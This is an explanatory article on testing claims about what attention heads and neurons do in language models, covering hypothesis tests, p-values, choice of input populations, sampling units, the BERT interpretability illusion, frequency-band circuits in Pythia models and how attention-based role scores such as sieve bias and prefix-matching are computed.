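# Testing claims about what a neural network component does: hypothesis tests, thresholds and attention scores

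## Components, roles and why one example is weak evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the work consists of assigning roles to components, the parts of the network. For example, a researcher might claim that one neuron responds to song titles, or that one attention head links a verb to its object. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that people now propose these methods for safety audits and regulatory compliance, and warns that unstable single estimates can lead to unjustified confidence about what a model does internally. How much confidence a claim about a role deserves depends on how many inputs the researchers checked, how they chose them, and what they compared the result with.

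### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The units of that network are called neurons, though researchers also use the word for a single number in a token's vector.

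Most of the early role claims were about BERT, a Google model whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. BERT's input has a marker token at the start and a separator token at the end of each passage.

From each token's vector, a head computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The score s(i, j) measures how well token i's query matches token j's key: it is their dot product divided by the square root of their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

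weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, n))]

The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights from one token always sum to 1. The head's output at token i is the weighted average of the value vectors. For example, if each word in "The cat chased mice" is a token, a head's scores from "chased" might be those in the second column.

| Token that receives attention | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
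|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| chased | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| mice | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 13.83 | 1.00 |

If the score for "cat" rises from 2 to 3, its weight rises to 0.76. The other three weights fall to 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10, although their scores stay the same. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a token's weight can fall because another token's score changed. BERT lets every token attend in both directions. Models that write text from left to right block attention to later tokens, so there "chased" would divide its attention among only the first three words.

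### What a role is

A role is a description of a component's job that is specific enough to check on any input. For example, "from a direct object, this head attends to the verb" is a role, because we can work out where the attention should go in any sentence with a direct object. "This head handles grammar" is too vague to check in this way.

The simplest roles concern position. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages and found four heads that on average put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Other heads follow syntax. In the tenth head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs.

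Delimiter heads attend to marker tokens such as the separator. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separator, compared with about 1/64 if the heads had spread their attention evenly. Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. In the object-to-verb head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator, and from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator hardly affect BERT's output.

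Induction heads continue repetitions. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to the B and makes B more likely as the next token. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the role by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the probability of the attended token. Attention weights are evidence only about the first property, so the effect of the head's output has to be measured separately.

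Different roles can also coincide in the same sentence. In "The cat chased mice", the word before "mice" is also the verb that takes "mice" as its object. A previous-token head and an object-to-verb head would both attend from "mice" to "chased", so this sentence can't distinguish them. In "The cat chased the mice", the previous-token head would attend from "mice" to "the" instead, which would distinguish the two. This overlap is common in practice. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on four language tasks and found that on average 70.9% of the heads with a syntactic role also had a local one, meaning that they attended to nearby tokens.

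### Hand-picked sentences and bare averages

Claims about the roles of attention heads date back to the paper that introduced the transformer. In its appendix, Vaswani and colleagues drew attention maps for a few sentences, with darker lines marking larger weights. In one map, many heads attended from the verb "making" to distant words that complete the phrase "making ... more difficult". In another, two heads attended sharply from "its", and the caption describes them as apparently involved in working out what a pronoun refers to. The hedge was appropriate because a map records what a head did on one sentence, and the appendix doesn't count the pronouns for which the same two heads attended to words other than the referent.

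Clark and colleagues tested attention heads on newspaper text in which linguists had already marked the grammatical relations. They treated the word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess and counted correct guesses. The object-to-verb head was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. A lucky choice of sentences is unlikely to explain that gap. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the same comparison gives 70.4% for the head and 70.2% for the rule, and without a margin of error we can't tell whether the head is better.

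An average alone can also hide how much scores vary between inputs. Suppose one head's role score (a number that is high when the head does its job) is 4 on each of ten inputs, while a second head scores 1 on nine inputs and 31 on the tenth. Both average 4, but only the first head does its job regularly. Pande and colleagues found this problem in BERT, using a score that compares attention to the tokens a role singles out with attention to all tokens. One head's average over the sampled inputs would have passed a cut-off of 3, but its scores varied so widely that a statistical test could not establish that the true mean was above 3. In a blog post also called *The Heads Hypothesis*, Pande (2021) wrote that most work on the interpretability of language models relied on averages of this kind or on hand-picked sentences.

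*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) repeats the complaint, arguing that a sceptical reader still cannot tell from a statement such as "this head is an induction head" whether the mechanism is real or a story fitted to noise. It proposes setting a numerical threshold before the analysis, so that a claim that misses it counts as failed and cannot be quietly replaced with a weaker one.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

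The usual shortcut for interpreting a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the simplest way to explain what makes a component activate, and lists illusions among its risks. The standard example of such an illusion is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021).

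They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and kept the final-layer vector of the start marker for each one. The vector has 768 numbers, and they treated each position as a neuron. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they sorted the sentences in each collection by activation and read the top ten.

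On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The network was the same for all three sets of text, but anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have reported a song-title neuron.

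To find out how general this was, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sets came from neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers, so there is no particular reason to expect them to have a role.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
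|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns. The result in the middle row most weakens the case that a neuron is special, because if an arbitrary mixture yields a convincing pattern as often as a neuron does, finding a pattern is no evidence for that claim.

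The samples are small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper gives no confidence intervals (ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the data). A standard 95% interval is about 61% to 91% for the neurons, 66% to 91% for the random directions and 5% to 31% for the random sentences. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between top sentences and random ones. Neurons might still be somewhat better or worse than random directions, but the data show no sign of a large difference.

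Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction tends to hold a cluster of sentences on one subject. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The cluster at the far end therefore changes with the collection. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another found 1.6.

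Some directions in BERT may still be meaningful. The researchers also checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. It did so for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels alone, and for 1.9% in all four collections. Some regularities therefore hold across all four, but many more are local to one kind of text, and ten top sentences from one collection cannot show whether a regularity is local or general.

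Their advice was to test an interpretation on several datasets. Shi and colleagues add that other datasets can refute a description that fits only one, but whether the network uses the direction is a separate causal question. Similar concerns now extend beyond top sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish, analysed a BERT with random weights on 300 film-review sentences. The network had learned nothing, yet uncorrected correlations and a simple classifier both appeared to find sentiment in it. The correlations are easier to deal with, because a standard correction for running many tests removes them. For neurons, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes evaluation across datasets as part of a minimum standard.

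### A small test of one head

A hypothesis test uses a sample of inputs to assess a claim about all of them. Suppose the claim is that a certain attention head attends to the previous token. A researcher draws 20 sequences at random from a large collection of text, picks one random token in each (never the first), and records a hit if the head's largest attention weight from that token goes to the token before it. The claim can then be stated as a hit rate above 50% over the whole collection. The researcher records 16 hits in the 20 sequences.

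The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the hit rate is 50% or lower. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This probability is highest when the rate is exactly 50%, so that each sequence behaves like a fair coin toss. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes, and 6,196 of them contain 16 or more hits, so the p-value is 0.006. The test is one-tailed because only high counts support the claim. A two-tailed test would also count results of 4 hits or fewer, and its p-value would be 0.012. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) recommend a one-sided test when the hypothesis is one-sided, as it is here, in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

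By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05, a cut-off they should fix in advance. With 20 sequences, that takes at least 15 hits, since 14 give a p-value of 0.058. A false positive means declaring the role for a head that lacks it, which happens 2.1% of the time if the head's true rate is 50%. A false negative means missing a role that the head has. A head with a true rate of 70% gets fewer than 15 hits 58% of the time, so failing the test on so small a sample is very weak evidence that the role is absent. Thirteen hits, for example, would give a p-value of 0.13, which leaves the question open.

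A p-value of 0.006 is calculated by assuming that the head does not have the role, so it is not the probability that the role claim is false. That probability also depends on how common the role is. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate heads have the role and a hit rate of 70%, while the other 90 lack it and have a hit rate of 50%. On average, 1.30 of the first group and 0.42 of the second will score exactly 16 hits. About 24% of the heads with that score (0.42 out of 1.72) therefore do not have the role, although each has a p-value of 0.006. If half the candidates had the role, the figure would be about 3%.

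The American Statistical Association included this warning in its six principles on p-values, which Retraction Watch reproduced in *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The mistake persists, though. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it among students, researchers and teachers of statistics.

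Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including assumptions about how the data were selected. If the researcher had looked through attention maps first and kept 20 sequences on which the head did well, the p-value of 0.006 would be meaningless. If all 20 sequences had been Quora questions, the test would have been sound for Quora questions but given no evidence about novels.

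## Stating a role as a claim about a population of inputs

The small test could give a p-value because it tested a precise claim, that across a stated collection of text, the head's largest attention weight goes to the previous token more than half the time. Published role claims are often vaguer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a question such as "What does this head do?" often leaves the target of inference unstated. They ask researchers to name an estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a mismatch between estimand and claim as an error in its own right, in which a researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong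 quantity.

### The five parts of a claim

"This head links verbs to their subjects" becomes testable once a researcher specifies five things.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | One attention head in one trained copy of BERT |
| Role score | The attention weight from a verb to its subject, divided by the average weight from that verb to all tokens. If a sequence has several verbs, the average of their scores |
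| Population of inputs | Wikipedia sentences in which a parser finds at least one verb with a subject |
| Summary of the population | The mean score |
| Threshold | 3 |

The claim is then that, over all Wikipedia sentences that contain a verb with a subject, this head's mean score is above 3. A score of 1 means the subject gets an even share of the verb's attention. In the earlier example, "chased" gave 0.53 of its attention to "cat". The average weight over the four tokens is 0.25, so the score for that sentence is 2.1.

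The definition of the component has to include the trained weights. Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on each of four language tasks before testing it, so a head with the same layer and number was a different component in each model. The role score also includes any tool used to compute it. They identified grammatical relations with an automatic parser, and wherever the parser picks the wrong subject, the score measures attention to the wrong word.

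The population must contain only inputs for which the score is defined. One role in one study was attending within the current sentence of a two-sentence input. The researchers found no heads with this role in one of their four tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews, where each input is a single sentence. The inputs explain this result, so it gives no reason to think that the heads lost an ability.

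The verb in the claim also has to match the score. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that sometimes refuses requests. If the activations in one layer predict whether it will refuse, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Similarly, a high score built from attention weights supports "this head attends from verbs to their subjects", but the claim "the model uses this head to make verbs agree with their subjects" requires an experiment that changes the head's output.

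*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says researchers should be able to state such choices if asked, but need not write them in formal notation in every paper. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. A researcher who browses attention maps for ideas doesn't need to specify any of the five parts until an idea becomes a claim.

### Mean, median or share of inputs

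The same claim about the subject-verb head can use any of three summaries.

| Summary | Claim | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The mean score is above 3 | Averaged over the population, the subject gets more than three times an even share | Whether most sentences show any preference |
| Median | The median score is above 3 | At least half of the sentences score above 3 | What happens in the other half |
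| Share | More than 90% of sentences score above 3 | The head favours the subject in nearly all sentences | How far above 3 the scores are, and why the rest fall short |

The share claim needs two thresholds, one for the score of a single sentence and one for the share of sentences. The median claim is close to a share claim with the second threshold set at 50%.

To see how the summaries differ, suppose a head scores 1 on 90% of sentences and 25 on the other 10%. In a 50-token sentence, the head scores 25 if half of the verb's attention goes to the subject. The mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so the claim "mean above 3" is true, and a test with a large enough sample would confirm it. Yet the head shows no preference for the subject in 90% of sentences. The table compares this head (A) with three others.

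| Head | Scores in the population | Mean | Median | Share above 3 | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% score 1, 10% score 25 | 3.40 | 1 | 10% | Mean only |
| B | 95% score 4, 5% score 1 | 3.85 | 4 | 95% | All three |
| C | 60% score 4, 40% score 1 | 2.80 | 4 | 60% | Median only |
| D | 92% score 3.1, 8% score 0.5 | 2.89 | 3.1 | 92% | Median and share |

Head D narrowly fails the mean claim, and no head that passes the share claim can fail the mean claim by much. Scores are never negative, so if more than 90% of sentences score above 3, the mean must be above 2.7. But a head can pass the mean claim and fall far short of the share claim. In a population of 50-token sentences, the highest possible score is 50. If a little over 4% of sentences score 50 and the rest score 1, the mean is above 3.

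The right summary depends on what the claim is for. The mean is a reasonable measure of how much attention a head gives to subjects overall, and head A gives them more than head C. But "this head has the job of attending to subjects" suggests regular behaviour, which only the median and the share address. Pande and colleagues used the mean, with one score per sequence, 1,000 sequences per task and a threshold of 3. They contrast this with an earlier rule by Voita and colleagues (2019), who called a head local if its largest weight went to a neighbouring token in at least 90% of cases. That rule requires regularity but ignores the size of the weight, so a head that gives 0.06 to its neighbour and 0.05 to every other token would pass.

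A distribution like head A's often means that the population mixes two kinds of input. Perhaps the 10% are all questions, and the head attends to subjects only in questions. "In questions, this head attends from verbs to their subjects" would then be a better claim, with a smaller population and a much higher score. The researcher has to test it on new questions, because the claim was based on the old ones.

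### Choosing the population

Researchers mostly draw their inputs from natural text, from templates written for a task, or from random tokens.

| Population | Example | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Wikipedia sentences | The head behaves this way, on average or usually, in text of that kind | The same behaviour in other kinds of text, or one role over another that coincides with it |
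| Task template | "The key near the cabinets is" | The head behaves this way in that construction, with other explanations controlled | The same behaviour in other constructions |
| Random repeated tokens | Twenty random tokens, then the same twenty again | The head responds to repetition when grammar and meaning are absent | The same behaviour in ordinary text, where other cues compete |

Natural text suits a claim about what a head usually does, but it doesn't separate the roles a head may have. Pande and colleagues found that the overlap between syntactic and local heads ranged from 42.1% to 88.8% across the four tasks. Both the text and the trained weights changed from task to task, so the study can't show which caused the differences.

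A template can separate such roles. In "The key near the cabinets is", the nearest noun to the verb is not its subject, so a head that attends to "key" is not just picking the nearest noun. However, testing on one template supports only a narrower claim, because the result may not hold when the same task is reworded. In a well-known template task, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on this task from Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced the circuit for each prompt. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers identify as carrying out a task. In three language models, different templates led to systematically different circuits. The same head could even keep its general role while carrying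 different internal signals.

Repeated sequences of random tokens have no meaning or grammar, so a model that continues one correctly can only have copied from the earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues therefore used them to define induction heads. The result shows that a head copies under those conditions, but not how often it copies in newspaper articles, which are a different population of inputs.

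Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines each reported score as an average over a declared distribution of inputs and of interventions (deliberate changes to a network's internal values). One experiment compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a version that had half the units in one layer removed. Each test swapped some internal values between two images and checked whether both networks still gave the same answer. They agreed on about 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. The two figures describe different populations of tests, so they don't conflict. Asiaee adds that a precise estimate for a declared distribution does not guarantee that the score captures the mechanism of interest.

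The sample also has to match the declared population, or be reweighted to match it. Suppose that 10% of a collection's sentences are questions, and a researcher who suspects that the head fails on questions samples 100 questions and 100 statements. The head passes on 20 of the questions and 90 of the statements. The raw share is 110 out of 200, or 55%, but this estimates the share for a population that is half questions. Weighting each type of sentence by its frequency in the collection gives an estimate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90% = 83%. Asiaee uses the same kind of reweighting so that an evaluator can concentrate on interventions likely to expose failures without changing the claim.

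No population is uniquely correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that researchers can choose the terms of a study so that their preferred explanation comes out best. It asks them to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### Why the sampling unit is the sequence

The sampling unit is the item that a researcher draws independently from the population. For attention heads, this is normally a whole sequence. If 100 sequences contain ten verbs each, the researcher has 1,000 verb scores but only 100 independent draws. Verbs in the same sequence share its topic, style and length, and the head divides its attention among the same tokens for each verb. If the head does well on one verb, it will probably do well on the others in that sequence, so treating all 1,000 scores as independent would make the p-value too small.

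The unit also affects what the researcher estimates. Suppose one sequence has a single verb, with a score of 9, and another has nine verbs, each with a score of 1. The average per sequence is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, while the average per verb is (9 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.8. With a threshold of 3, these averages lead to opposite conclusions. Either can be the right target, but the researcher has to specify which one the claim is about. Even if the target is the average per verb, the researcher must still treat sequences as the independent items when calculating uncertainty.

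Whole sequences can be related too. Ten passages from the same article share an author and a subject, so if the researcher draws articles at random and takes ten passages from each, the article is the sampling unit.

Filling the template "The key near the cabinets is" with 50 singular and 50 plural nouns yields 2,500 sentences, and the subject is four words before the verb in every one. A head that always attended four places back, regardless of the words, would find the subject in all 2,500. A random sample of these sentences is a valid sample of the template's sentences, but it provides close to one observation about subjects and verbs in English, because the distance between them never varies. Testing a claim about constructions in general requires a sample of constructions, with the template as the sampling unit.

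### Word frequency in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only one feature of the population, word frequency, to study whether a model handles common and rare words with different circuits. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data.

The main task was to copy random tokens. Each input had five tokens, a target, ten distractors and then the first five tokens again, after which the model had to predict the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and filled each input with words from a single band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. For every condition they drew three separate sets of words and generated 1,500 inputs from each. The four larger models got at least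 92.9% of the answers right in every band. The smallest got only 30% to 67% right, so its results are harder to interpret.

#### Labels for the heads

The researchers also gave each head a label, using a rule that contains all five parts of a claim. The population was the copying inputs, and the role scores were attention weights from the last token. The summary was the mean, and the thresholds were 0.20 for attention to the previous token, 0.30 for attention to the start token and 0.15 for induction. A head's highest ratio of score to threshold also had to be at least 1.5 times its next highest. Most heads without a clear top score got the label "diffuse".

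With the model, task and rule fixed, labels agreed across the three draws of random words for 77–87% of heads. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7–35% of the labels.

The induction label also depended on how induction was defined. The rule measured attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas Olsson and colleagues' definition concerns attention to the token after that occurrence, which in this task is the answer. Labels under the two definitions agreed for 86.9% of heads. High overall agreement is weak evidence that two definitions pick out the same heads when, as here, few heads qualify under either. Only 2–6% of the heads in each model, about 27 in total, received the label under the first definition, while 100 of the 1,088 heads passed the 0.15 threshold under Olsson and colleagues' definition. Even if the two groups had no head in common, the definitions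 would agree that the other 961 heads, or 88%, are not induction heads.

#### Different circuits, same work

The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a procedure that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's output. They ran it on three draws for each combination of five models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The table's overlap columns show the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. For the last two columns, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and recorded the gain in accuracy.

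| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But 81–97% of the gain from connections "specific" to one band carried over to the other bands. A researcher who compared only the connections might have missed this and concluded that the models use separate mechanisms for common and rare words. Most of the "specific" connections were also unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of the three draws. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five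 conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization.

They also took the model's internal vector at the last token of one input and inserted it while the model processed another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first input's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But in three of the five models, they swapped the vector after the final layer, where replacing it amounts to replacing the answer, so the accuracy gains are better evidence that the circuits are interchangeable.

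The home band still has a small advantage of about 2 to 3 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to their method of disabling connections, because it vanished when they set the disabled signals to zero. That check is weak for the three largest models because their accuracy fell close to zero under it. When the researchers replaced the disabled signals with averages instead, the advantage was not significant in any model, but the estimates for those three were larger, at about 5 to 7 points. The data are stronger evidence against separate circuits for common and rare words than against a slight preference.

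#### The positive control and the second task

A method that can't detect real differences would also make circuits look interchangeable. To check for this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the feed-forward networks did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different components.

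The method found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This shows that the method can detect a division between attention heads and feed-forward networks in a small, purpose-built model. Two mechanisms in a large language model might differ much less, and the control does not test that case.

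In the second task, which used a subject-verb template, the model chose between "is" and "are" after an intervening noun whose number was opposite to the subject's. Three bands could be matched for word length. Circuits from the same draw shared test data, so the researchers shuffled the three band labels within each draw rather than treat the results as independent. This allows 6 orders per draw and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements over three draws. The p-value is the fraction of arrangements with a home-band advantage at least as large as the real one, so it can't be lower than 1/216, or about 0.005. The advantages ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only the 410M model's was significant after correction for testing five models.

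The population behind the claim that circuits are interchangeable is limited to two artificial tasks, one family of models and inputs that differ in word frequency. There were too few of the rarest words for the matched comparison. The copying test could reliably detect home-band advantages only above about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all token positions at once, so the test could not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions.

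## Scores that measure a role from attention weights

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that some heads gained or lost the induction label when the score measured attention to a neighbouring token instead. Every role score involves choices like this. Four scores recur in research on attention heads: the share of cases in which a head's largest weight goes to the right token, the sieve bias score, the prefix-matching score and the retrieval score.

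### Where the largest weight falls

The simplest score counts how often the largest weight goes to the token that the role singles out:

largest-weight share = (tokens whose largest weight falls on the expected token) / (tokens that have an expected token)

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied it to the 48 heads that process the English sentence in transformers that translate from English. For a positional role, the expected token is at a fixed distance, such as one place to the left. For a syntactic role, the CoreNLP parser identifies the expected token. They scored each relation separately in each direction, since a head that attends from verbs to subjects may not attend from subjects to verbs. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head found the verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for a rule that always picks the most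 common distance.

Suppose a head gives these weights from three verbs:

| Verb | Weight on its subject | Largest weight on any other token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.20 | Hit |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.11 | Hit |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.46 | Miss |

The share is 2/3, or 67%. The second verb counts as a hit and the third does not, even though the third gives its subject almost four times as much attention. Ignoring the size of the weights mattered little for the positional heads of Voita and colleagues, because the largest weight averaged more than 0.8 for each head.

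They also ignored the end-of-sentence marker when looking for the largest weight, because they did not consider it a real token. A head that gives 0.90 to the marker, 0.06 to the subject and less to every other word would therefore count as a hit, although it barely attends to the subject.

### The sieve bias score

Pande and colleagues wanted one score that would work for every role. Their 2021 study is now mainly useful for its method, because the model it examined is old. They trained their own copy of BERT's base version, which has 144 heads, and fine-tuned it separately on four tasks: matching questions to passages that answer them, two kinds of paraphrase detection, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They then ran 1,000 test sequences from each task through the model and used the spaCy parser to find the syntactic relations.

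For each role and each token, they define a sieve, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to from there. The local sieve contains the tokens at most two places away, including the token itself. The syntactic sieve contains the tokens that the parser links to the current one, for example as its subject. The block sieve contains the tokens in the same sentence, and the delimiter sieve contains the marker tokens. The score compares the average weight on the sieve with the average weight on everything:

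sieve bias = (total weight on the sieve / number of tokens in the sieve) / (total weight on all tokens / number of tokens in the sequence)

For example, BERT's input for "The cat chased the mice into the barn" has ten tokens if each word is one token. A head might give these weights from "chased":

| Start marker | The | cat | chased | the | mice | into | the | barn | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
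| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The weights sum to 1, so the average over all ten tokens is 0.10. Dividing each sieve's average by 0.10 gives the scores:

| Role | Sieve from "chased" | Average weight on the sieve | Sieve bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (subject) | cat | 0.30 / 1 = 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Local | The, cat, chased, the, mice | 0.60 / 5 = 0.12 | 1.2 |
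| Block | All eight words | 0.70 / 8 = 0.0875 | 0.9 |
| Delimiter | Start marker, separator | 0.30 / 2 = 0.15 | 1.5 |

The score for a sequence is the average of the scores from all the tokens that have a sieve. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

Pande and colleagues describe a score of 3 as three times the attention outside the sieve, but their formula compares the sieve with all tokens, including those in the sieve. In the example, "cat" gets 3.0 times the average over all ten tokens and 3.9 times the average over the other nine. The gap is wider for larger sieves. If the five local tokens received 0.75 of the attention, they would average three times as much as the tokens outside the sieve, but the score would be only 1.5.

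The highest possible score is the number of tokens in the sequence divided by the number in the sieve. In the example, that is 10 for the subject role, 2 for the local role and 1.25 for the block role, so the same score means different things for different roles.

This ceiling also conflicts with the published results. Pande and colleagues report block heads at a threshold of 3, but under the printed formula a perfect block head averages only about 2 on a two-sentence input. Suppose the input has n tokens, a of them in the first sentence. Each of those a tokens scores n/a, so their scores add up to n. The scores in the second sentence also add up to n, so the average over all n tokens is 2, whatever the lengths of the sentences. Marker tokens change this only slightly. Pande and colleagues' token count may have included something more, such as the padding that brings short inputs up to a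 fixed length.

### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the induction role. The input is a run of N random tokens followed by the same run again. From each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, average those weights:

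prefix-matching score = [weight(N+1, 2) + weight(N+2, 3) + … + weight(2N, N+1)] / N

With four tokens, the input might be K R M T K R M T. Suppose a head's attention weights are 0.8 from the second K to the first R, 0.6 from the second R to the first M, 0.7 from the second M to the first T, and 0.3 from the second T to the second K, which follows the first T. The score is the average of these weights, 2.4 / 4 = 0.60.

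Other versions of the score give different numbers for the same head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the last pair and divides by N − 1, which gives 0.70 here. The difference would be negligible with the paper's 1,000-token runs. The code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), from the interpretability library TransformerLens, produces a larger difference. By default, it divides the weight on the expected pairs by all of the head's attention, including attention from the first copy, where there is nothing to match. The example then scores 2.4 / 8 = 0.30, and a perfect induction head scores only 0.5.

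The original version, by Olsson and colleagues, repeats 25 random tokens four times and averages the result over ten such inputs. They describe attention to tokens that "preceded" the current token in earlier repeats, but their definition of the role makes clear that they mean the token that followed it, which is the one that should come next.

Using four copies creates another ambiguity, because a token has one correct target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth. Its weights on those targets can total at most 1 in each copy, so an average over all six pairs cannot exceed 3/6 = 0.5. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, repeated 50 tokens four times and found scores of up to 0.98 in the language model Llama-3-8B. They must have added the weights on the different targets or counted only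 one target per token.

About 3% of the heads in that model scored 0.3 or more, but Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.34 (standard deviation 0.05) in Llama-3.1-8B. The model versions, the lengths of the runs and the choice of tokens all differed, but a gap this large suggests the calculations differed too. Without the code, readers can't safely compare prefix-matching scores from different studies.

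The choice of random tokens also affects the score. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that handles text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture. High scores were distributed similarly across the heads each time, but their strength varied.

The score also misses looser forms of induction because it requires an exact repeat. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) computed a similar score on ordinary text in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", matching the rhyme instead of the word. Other heads matched words across languages or matched the first items of two lists.

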